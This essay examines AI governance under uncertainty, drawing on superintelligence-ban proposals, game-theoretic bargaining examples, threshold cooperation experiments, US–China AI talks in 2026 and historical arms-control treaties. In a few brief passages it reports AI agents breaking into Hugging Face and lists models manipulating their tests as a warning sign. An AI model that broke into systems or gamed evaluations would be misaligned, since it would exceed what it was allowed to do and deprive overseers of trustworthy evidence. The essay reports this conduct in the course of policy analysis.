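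*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. A government can build that ability without using it immediately, for instance by tracking chips and agreeing with other states on how inspections would work. This would preserve more choices than a permanent ban or no preparation. It still has drawbacks, since a government with the power to halt AI research could misuse it, and ending a pause would not help patients who died while it delayed a cure. Unlike an extinction, though, a bad rule can be reversed, even if slowly.

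### The case for limits now

Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. His case does not depend on any particular probability. He argues that developers do not understand how their models work, that research on controlling AI is falling further behind AI's capabilities, and that no technical solution is in sight. One careful company would not help much, because another company or country could go ahead without the same care.

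He also thinks a ban is feasible for now. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to designs by Nvidia in the United States, with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Satellites can detect the data centres, which use as much power as small cities. Countries in the agreement could use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone who broke the ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act without waiting for another warning.

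The feasibility argument is the strongest part of his case, but it also implies a limit on what a ban could achieve. If falling compute needs will make monitoring impossible within years, a ban already in force will become impossible to monitor too, unless the parties also restrict research or hardware. A ban might then delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. The AI Futures Project has proposed something closer to that. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people cannot stop superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

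Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar weakness. As he says, nobody has detonated one in a conflict since 1945. But several more countries have acquired them since then, and by his own account a single superintelligence could be enough to cause disaster. Yoshua Bengio accepts much of the same reasoning about risk, and in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* he identifies coordination as the main obstacle. He writes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could simply apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating uncontrolled AGI. But countries and companies have separate interests, which a payoff table with one decision-maker leaves out.

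Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown in AI development quickly gained the support of Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and more cautious support from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The White House opposed it, as Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. The company leaders see evidence that outsiders do not, which gives their warning some weight, but their companies might also benefit if rules kept newer competitors out.

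### The case against relying on speculative probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They say there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. In their view, a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk. They also argue that when a state restricts people's freedom, it owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert's intuition does not provide such reasons.

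*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) favours policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. It recommends building resilience, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. It warns that confining AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. It also predicts that AI will spread through the economy slowly, which would give institutions time to adjust.

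An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that regulators need not wait for a precise estimate before they start to address a danger. It treats a 10% estimate as experts' best guess under substantial uncertainty. It accepts that limits would be unjustified if the benefits they blocked, which are also uncertain, outweighed the harms.

With the costs in the first example, a government that rejects limits is also betting, in effect, that the risk is below 4%, whether or not it states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a better reason to forbid something than to leave it alone, a principle most legal systems accept. Their preference for resilience is harder to defend against the worst outcomes, because resilience means recovering from damage, and recovery from extinction or permanent loss of control is impossible. Their expectation of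 slow adoption is also a forecast. Faster progress in AI companies makes that forecast riskier to rely on but does not refute it, since hospitals and ministries may still take years to change.

Their objection is strongest against an expensive, permanent ban that a government justifies with one contested number. It is much weaker against inspections, incident reporting or temporary limits, which governments can justify with weaker evidence because these measures cost less and are reversible.

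### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11 without first agreeing how likely it is. They ask whether the event is plausible, how much damage it would do, and whether anyone is ready for it. The RAND report applies the same approach to AI, and matches different policies to different kinds of evidence:

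- Governments should build technical expertise, testing capacity and international forums now, because these are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050.
- Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, before its developer releases it, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts say.
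- Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need to set up the insurance and retraining systems years earlier.

The report describes harm from both too little preparation and too much. Too little could leave dangerous models in use without safeguards, and the failure would be obvious. The harm from too much is harder to see. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The report's advice is sensible, but it does little to resolve the most serious disagreements between governments. Few governments object to hiring experts, but a compute cap requires them to accept a definite loss for an uncertain benefit.

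Sarma and colleagues also want governments to name in advance the developments that would make them reassess their plans, such as an AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own. At METR's latest doubling time, the 50% time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to two working weeks, about 80 hours, by roughly May 2027. The models would still fail about half of the tasks of that length, and Sarma and colleagues do not specify how reliable the AI has to be.

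The other example is AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Whether this has happened depends on what counts as research and as automation. Google DeepMind had met this trigger by October 2026 if it is enough for AI to write most of the production code, but not if the AI has to work unaided, because most code changes still needed a person's help.

AI systems' scores on tests of research skill have risen quickly. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve an existing model. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% by March 2026 and 44.7% by August, when Intology's Locus system set the record using Claude Opus 5. With more computing power, Locus also trained models that collectively beat the official version of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which people had tuned to follow instructions. The benchmark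 covers only one part of AI research, so its scores don't show how much of that research AI has automated. But a government that had adopted this trigger in early 2026 would have had good reason to reassess by the autumn.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers should start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Yet if a trigger only requires officials to meet, they can meet and do nothing. A government could make the less disruptive responses automatic, such as giving inspectors access to a company's internal test results, and leave more disruptive ones, such as a halt in training, to ministers. The inspectors'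 findings could give ministers better evidence before they had to decide, though a badly chosen trigger would waste some of the inspectors' time.

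## How does uncertainty affect negotiations between states?

A government that limits AI on its own risks letting another state build what it gave up, so most proposals for strict limits depend on an agreement. Theorists disagree about whether uncertainty makes such agreements easier or harder to reach. In laboratory experiments, groups usually prevented a shared disaster when they knew how much effort it would take, and almost never did when they had to guess within a wide range. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but not to limit it. Uncertainty probably contributed to that choice, although officials' statements point more directly to competition and distrust.

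### The veil of uncertainty

The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that uncertainty can help states agree on rules. A state that cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt it has little reason to hold out for one that favours it, so it is more willing to accept one that is fair to all. Young called this a "veil of uncertainty", a phrase he took from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan.

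Suppose coastal states are writing a rule on who pays for oil spills. If none of them knows whose tanker will sink or whose beaches the oil will reach, each is about as likely to cause a spill as to suffer one, so all of them can accept a rule that the state responsible pays. A state that owned most of the tankers would expect to pay most of the costs and would resist the rule.

The veil depends on states being unsure of their own future position. Doubt about how bad spills will be in general does not have the same effect. Kolstad's *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2003) similarly distinguishes "systematic" uncertainty, about the problem as a whole, from "distributional" uncertainty, about how costs and benefits fall on different states.

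The veil of uncertainty is thin for a cap on training compute. The American and Chinese governments both know that American companies lead in models and chips, so each can estimate who would give up more. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours arms control for AI partly because a general slowdown helps whoever is behind. The veil is much thicker for accidents, because neither government knows whose model will be the first to cause a serious one. Under Young's theory, we would therefore expect agreement on accident warnings well before agreement on caps.

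### Waiting to learn more

According to the opposing theory, uncertainty makes agreement harder. States that disagree about a danger also disagree about how much to sacrifice to avoid it, and those with doubts would rather wait for better evidence. When US President George W. Bush told senators in March 2001 that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, he cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" as well as the cost to consumers.

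Each state also fears being the only one to hold back. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead in a technology of great strategic importance. China has the same worry about secret American work.

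Waiting for more information might not make agreement easier. In *Learning and international environmental agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2008) modelled states that expect to learn more about climate damage and found that the prospect of learning, whether complete or partial, generally reduces the total welfare an agreement achieves.

In an invented example, ten identical states can each make one cut in emissions, which costs 10 units. Each cut benefits every state by either 3 or 6 units, with equal odds. A state joins the agreement only if the agreement would collapse without it, because a state that stays out benefits from the others' cuts without making its own. Membership therefore stops at the smallest number of states for which cutting is worthwhile.

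| What states know when they join | Members | Total gain for all ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Each cut brings every state 3 | 4 | 80 |
| Each cut brings every state 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Only the average, 4.5 | 3 | 105 |

States gain 90 on average if they learn the true figure before joining, and 105 if they know only its average. Learning that the problem is serious shrinks the agreement, because two members are then enough to make cuts worthwhile and the other eight contribute nothing. If the states learned the figure after joining but before cutting, only two would join, they would cut only when the benefit was 6, and the average gain would fall to 50.

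The model weakens the argument for postponing AI negotiations until the evidence is clear. Better evidence might also make agreement harder by showing which states stand to gain most from AI, if that is still uncertain. Ignorance is not valuable in itself, however. A single government always does at least as well with free information, and an agreement that penalised outsiders would have less trouble with free riders. The two theories can both be true, because uncertainty may tempt states to wait even though they would find it easier to agree now.

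### The threshold experiments

Many shared dangers have a threshold beyond which damage suddenly becomes much worse. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people cooperate to avoid crossing one. They paid 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions.

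Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips themselves. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

With a threshold of 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. In the uncertain versions, players knew only a range of equally likely values, and a computerised spinning wheel picked one after they had bought their chips.

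| What was uncertain | Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold | 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold. Of the 20 groups that did not know it, only four bought enough chips to have any chance of success. That chance was at most 20%, and all four failed when the wheel was spun. In each of the two groups that knew the threshold but still failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

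Players who didn't know the threshold also kept their promises less often. They proposed higher targets, averaging about 167 chips compared with about 150 in the other versions. But 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain, and 75% did so when both values were uncertain, compared with 2% when players knew the threshold.

The incentives explain most of this. If a group knows it needs 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05 back. A selfish player would not pay €1 to get €0.20 back, even though the ten players together would gain €2. Players who know the threshold have a selfish reason to contribute, provided that the others do too.

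By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and 500 students, again in ten groups of ten for each version:

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
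|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145–155, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140–160, every group suffered the loss. The results in the first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which means the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

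In those games players chose only once, and the range never changed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a longer version played by 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player could pay up to $4 a round from a $40 fund. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups began with a range of $0 to $240, and an unexpected warning halfway through narrowed it.

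| What groups knew | Groups, out of ten, that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 throughout | 9 |
| $0–240 throughout | 3 |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 4 |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 7 |

The narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but the increase from three successful groups to seven could be chance, because each version had only ten groups. Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe. So a narrow warning can reverse a decline in payments, but players still tend to pay slightly too little.

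### From poker chips to AI

Uncertainty about AI seems to fall outside the range in which groups had some success, which was about 3% either side of the middle value. Nobody can say even to within a factor of ten how much training compute would produce a model that people could not control, or whether compute is the right thing to measure. Writing a compute threshold into a treaty would not solve this problem, because a state that crosses a line chosen by negotiators faces no automatic consequences.

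However, the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If each player had stood to lose €150, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and the otherwise hopeless range of 100–200 would have been narrow enough for cooperation. A government that believes AI could end its existence has a selfish reason for restraint even if it has only a vague idea of where the danger begins. Similarly, in the theory behind the experiments, Barrett (2012, *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*) found that even a known threshold helps only when the benefit of avoiding catastrophe is high compared with the cost.

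For the same reason, the finding about the size of the loss is less reassuring than it looks. Every player knew that the loss would be at least €10 and would average €15, which made it well worth avoiding. Governments have no agreed average for the loss from an AI catastrophe, and some experts consider a catastrophe so unlikely that the expected loss is close to zero. The wheel gave the players exact odds, so in Knight's terms they faced risk rather than uncertainty. The experiments did not test what happens when players disagree about the odds, or about whether a threshold exists at all.

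Two other differences between AI and the game make cooperation on AI harder. A player who bought no chips saved a few euros but gained no power over the others, whereas a state that ignores limits on AI might gain a military or economic lead. Generous players could also make up for a selfish one, but a single reckless developer might cause an AI disaster. The small number of leading states makes cooperation easier. Two governments lead in AI, and they can watch each other, bargain for years and retaliate, which the game's ten anonymous students could not do.

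Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of crossing a threshold is too weak to enforce cooperation, a treaty needs other incentives, such as trade restrictions on states that stay out. States that control the supply of advanced chips could use that control as a similar incentive.

### Two states that disagree about the risk

A simple example shows how two states could agree to limit AI while still disagreeing about the risk. The limits cost each state 2 units, a catastrophe costs each of them 100, and the limits halve the probability of catastrophe if both states adopt them. The worried state puts the risk at 10%, so it expects the limits to save it 5 units, for a net gain of 3. The sceptical state puts the risk at 1%, so it expects to save only 0.5 units, for a net loss of 1.5. Any state that puts the risk below 4% would expect a net loss.

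The worried state can pay the sceptical one to join. Any payment between 1.5 and 3 units leaves both better off by their own estimates. With a payment of 2, for example, the worried state gains 1 and the sceptical state gains 0.5. The payment could be money, trade concessions or access to technology. A right to leave the agreement might also make joining more attractive. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that some countries seem to have used bilateral deals to encourage less motivated countries in global climate talks.

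*Hidden beliefs* can prevent the payment. A state that privately puts the risk at 5% would gain 0.5 units from limits without being paid, but it can claim to believe 1% and ask for compensation. Suppose the worried state can make one final offer. If it offers 1.5, both a sceptic and a bluffer will accept, and the worried state keeps a gain of 1.5. If it offers nothing, only a bluffer will accept, but the worried state keeps the full 3. So it does better by offering nothing whenever it thinks a bluff is more likely than not. If it offers nothing and the other state really is sceptical, they reach no deal, although both would have gained from one.

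Neither side can easily prove that its interest in safety is sincere. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was interested in discussing AI guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese commentators believed that the talks later that year came at Washington's request, because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Each side attributed the other's interest in safety to the state of the AI race.

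Concern about *relative power* shrinks the range of payments that both states will accept. Access to advanced chips is an obvious offer for the United States to make to China, but it would strengthen a competitor. If the worried state counts every unit it hands over as a loss of 2, it will hand over at most 1.5 units, which is the least that the sceptical state will accept. Neither state then gains from the deal, and any further loss to either would end it.

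*Weak verification* means the worried state may pay and get nothing in return. By its own estimate, the sceptical state gains 1.5 units if it takes the money and then ignores the limits. Even at the lowest possible payment, the worried state will refuse if it thinks the chance of cheating is above 30%. It could pay in instalments after each inspection, but this would work only if inspectors could detect cheating.

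Disagreement about the risk can also make one kind of agreement easier to reach. Suppose both states promise to adopt limits only if an agreed warning sign appears, and that the sign always appears in time if a catastrophe is coming and never otherwise. The sceptical state thinks it will almost certainly never have to act, so it expects to lose 0.02 units from the limits and save 0.5. The worried state expects a net gain of 4.8. Both would sign without any payment. The sceptical state would still gain if the chance of a false alarm were below about 24%.

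Wagman proposes an agreement of this type, in which governments would decide in advance on warning signs and slow specified work when they appeared. The signs could include a rapid increase in the research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough to deter it. The proposal depends on warnings that are early, clear and visible to both governments. METR's work at Anthropic showed that much of the best evidence on AI research is inside companies, and that even people with access to it can disagree about what it means.

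### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States and China announced their first arrangements on AI incidents after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. China's State Council described the same dialogue and channel but called the technology AI throughout.

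"Super intelligence" here is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Official Chinese reports, including Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), did not use it. The difference does little harm in an announcement, but a treaty limiting "superintelligence" would need one definition that both governments accepted.

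Berkowitz points out that the governments did not say which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November, their public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An alert could reveal what a country's unreleased models can do, so officials may hesitate to send one unless the rules require it.

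US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to share good practice on testing models before release. The arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the September summit as a whole, but reported that analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

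Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding in several ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would break the first version but could satisfy the last. The last version is also the easiest to keep, because neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war on its behalf.

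In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks would go further than the US–Chinese arrangement if they gave outsiders access to companies' models.

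### Talks without limits

Uncertainty could explain why the United States and China chose talks. A state that puts the risk at 1% will still accept a measure that has almost no downside, so states that disagree too much about the risk to accept a compute cap can still agree on a hotline. The veil of uncertainty could also explain the choice, since either country could be the one that needs a warning. But competition and distrust would lead to the same choice, because a hotline doesn't slow either country's AI development and works without inspectors.

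Officials' stated reasons are more informative, and the American ones are mostly about competition. Bessent said in May that keeping the US lead over China was "of utmost importance". In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but these officials had little to gain by hiding doubts about the science.

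China's motives are harder to judge. Its foreign minister said that the two leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That wording could reflect real concern, a wish to slow the country leading in AI, or both.

Dodge and Hochberg distrust agreements to limit AI because they expect China to sign them and then ignore them, while American courts enforce them at home. They also argue that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. The inspection problem is a serious objection to rules about how people use models, but a weaker one to limits on large training runs, which need chips and electricity that governments can at least partly track. Dodge and Hochberg identify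 chipmaking tools and power supplies as points where one country can slow another, though they doubt that controls on them are self-enforcing.

If doubt about the danger had been the main obstacle, the leading states should have moved towards limits after the events of summer and autumn 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway did declare that AI must stay under human control, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but neither Finland nor Norway is home to a leading developer of frontier models. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week that he agreed to the dialogue with Xi. A few months of diplomacy cannot settle the question, but this pattern fits competition better than scientific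 doubt.

Uncertainty still matters because it makes the race look worth winning. In the two-state example, a government certain of catastrophe would expect limits to save it 50 units, and would give up a lead worth 10 to get them. A government that puts the risk at 1% would expect to save only 0.5, so even a small lead would be worth more to it than the limits. Better evidence could reduce competition, but only if it showed that the winner would be in danger too. Evidence that AI is powerful, without evidence that it is hard to control, would give both governments another reason to race.

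## How has new technology made past treaties obsolete?

An agreement to limit a technology has to last while the technology changes, and past agreements have run into several problems. States competed in weapons that a treaty left uncapped, made each item it counted more powerful, or argued about whether its wording covered a new invention. Other rules expired before the weapons they covered worked, were written for an industry that did not develop, or set a threshold that ordinary products soon exceeded. But technology rarely ended an agreement by itself. Governments ended agreements, often for reasons that had little to do with new inventions.

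### Six ways for an agreement to age

Lawyers often call a rule obsolete without defining the word. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 legal works that use the term and found that only seven authors had tried to define it. Salvador defines an obsolete rule as one that has become less likely to do mostly good because circumstances have changed and its assumptions no longer hold. People may stop obeying such a rule, or obey it without achieving its aim. The aim may also have lapsed, or the rule may have started to do harm.

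Treaty drafters also need to know which assumption failed. Past agreements suggest at least six:

| How the agreement aged | What its drafters assumed | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | States would not compete much in weapons outside the cap | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 |
| Wrong unit | Each counted item would stay about as powerful | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
| Disputed coverage | The parties would agree on how the text applied to inventions | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 |
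| Short-lived ban | States would still want the ban once the weapon worked | Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 |
| Failed forecast | A new industry would soon arrive | Seabed-mining rules, 1982 |
| Moving threshold | Officials could keep a number in step with the market | US computer export limits, 1990s |

The drafters faced the same problem in each of these cases, but not every case is an obsolete treaty in the strict sense, which covers only treaties still in force. The balloon declaration lapsed, states rewrote the seabed rules before they took effect, and the computer limits were American regulations.

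Scholars cite these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can show how each kind of failure happens but not how often. Salvador's sample has a similar bias because it contains only works that discuss obsolete rules. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would need a list of all agreements on new technology, including those that caused no trouble. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite several weapons that states banned in advance, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space, and consider the laser ban a success so far.

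### Cruisers instead of battleships

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. It capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The Americans and the British could have 525,000 tons each, the Japanese 315,000, and the French and Italians 175,000 each. Aircraft carriers had a separate cap. Any other warship could displace no more than 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches, but a navy could build as many of these as it liked.

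All five navies soon began building cruisers close to both limits, although most of those they had built during the First World War were much smaller. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their heavy cruisers to 18, 15 and 12 ships respectively.

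Navies turned to cruisers because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped them from competing in battleships. They already knew how to build cruisers, so the shift did not depend on a new invention. The treaty still achieved a good deal, since the five signatories built very few capital ships for more than a decade and a 10,000-ton cruiser was far cheaper and weaker than a 35,000-ton battleship.

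If a treaty defines a banned weapon narrowly, states can switch to another version of the same weapon. Before the First World War, European powers banned the use of projectiles to release poison gas. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters instead, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable.

### More warheads in the same silos

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos and submarine missile tubes) for five years. Satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards, but the photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

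The freeze on missile launchers would have limited warheads only if each missile had kept carrying the same number. But engineers had already learned to fit one missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target, a design known as a MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers but replaced 550 of its single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, with up to ten warheads on its largest missile.

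| Land-based long-range missiles | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| United States, 1975 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| Soviet Union, mid-1980s | about 1,400 | about 6,400 |

The US Navy fitted 496 submarine tubes with missiles that carried about ten warheads each, nearly 5,000 warheads in total. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but both governments stayed within its limits for years afterward while adding many more warheads.

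Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, gives MIRVs as an example of "technology creep", which can change the strategic situation and start competition in new weapons. But the SALT I negotiators already knew about MIRVs, which the United States had first deployed in 1970, two years before it signed the agreement. Also in 1970, each side proposed a ban on terms that suited itself. The American version required inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet version allowed further testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. The negotiators settled on limiting launchers because both sides could count them and neither would accept the other's terms for anything more.

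### Lasers and "other physical principles"

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, had no end date. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Its drafters prepared for new technology. They defined a defensive system by its function and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under an attached text, Agreed Statement D, limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, "would be subject to discussion" and agreement between the parties.

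In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence, which came to include weapons in space. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based systems, and American lawyers disagreed about whether that ban included lasers:

- On the *narrow reading*, it did. The word "currently" showed that the list of components was only a description of 1972 technology. Statement D mattered for fixed systems on land, which the parties could develop and test but not deploy without a further agreement.
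- On the *broad reading*, it did not. If the treaty had already covered lasers, Statement D would have been unnecessary. The United States could therefore develop and test them anywhere, including in space, though it still needed Soviet agreement to deploy them.

The Reagan administration announced the broad reading in October 1985. Members of Congress and allied governments objected, and within days Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the programme would follow the narrow reading anyway. Senator Sam Nunn rejected the broad reading in 1987 after studying the negotiation and ratification records, and the Clinton administration formally dropped it in 1993. The drafters had foreseen the technology, but their clause left the two sides to agree on limits later, which caused eight years of argument about what applied in the meantime.

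The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived the dispute over Reagan's proposed laser defenses. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the United States needed to defend itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The military then installed interceptors in Alaska and California. These rockets relied on radar, so they were much more like the components listed in the treaty than like Reagan's lasers.

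Similar doubts arose about New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, explains that the treaty left out weapons that follow a ballistic path for less than half their flight, including many hypersonic ones. It did cover a glide vehicle launched on an intercontinental missile, such as Russia's Avangard. Specialists disagreed about other new Russian weapons. Nelson (2022), in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*, writes that the "exotic" systems appeared to fall under the treaty's limits, although the parties had not specifically included them. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American think tank CSBA, places some of them outside the treaty.

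Under New START, either the United States or Russia could bring up a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" for discussion in a joint commission. That procedure was useful only while both governments were willing to use it, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

### A five-year ban on bombing from the air

At the 1899 peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed not to launch explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The wording was broad enough to cover aeroplanes, which did not yet exist. Some delegates wanted a permanent ban. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, argued that explosives could not be aimed from the balloons of the day, but that better aircraft might strike accurately and shorten wars. The conference limited the ban to five years.

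The 1899 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons and similar new aircraft lapsed in 1905, before anyone had dropped a bomb from an aeroplane. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. These powers had accepted the ban when aerial bombing was impractical, and changed their minds as it became useful. In November 1911 an Italian pilot bombed Ottoman positions in Libya.

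Governments often choose short terms when they are unsure about their security. Nelson cites the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who found that states tend to choose shorter agreements in security negotiations. A short term protects them from getting stuck with a bad rule, but it also lets them abandon a good one as soon as it becomes a burden.

The renewed declaration was to last until the end of a third peace conference. The First World War prevented that conference from meeting, so the declaration has still not expired for the states that accepted it. The legal scholar Crootof coined the title of *Jurisprudential space junk* as a name for treaties like this, which stay in force much as dead satellites stay in orbit.

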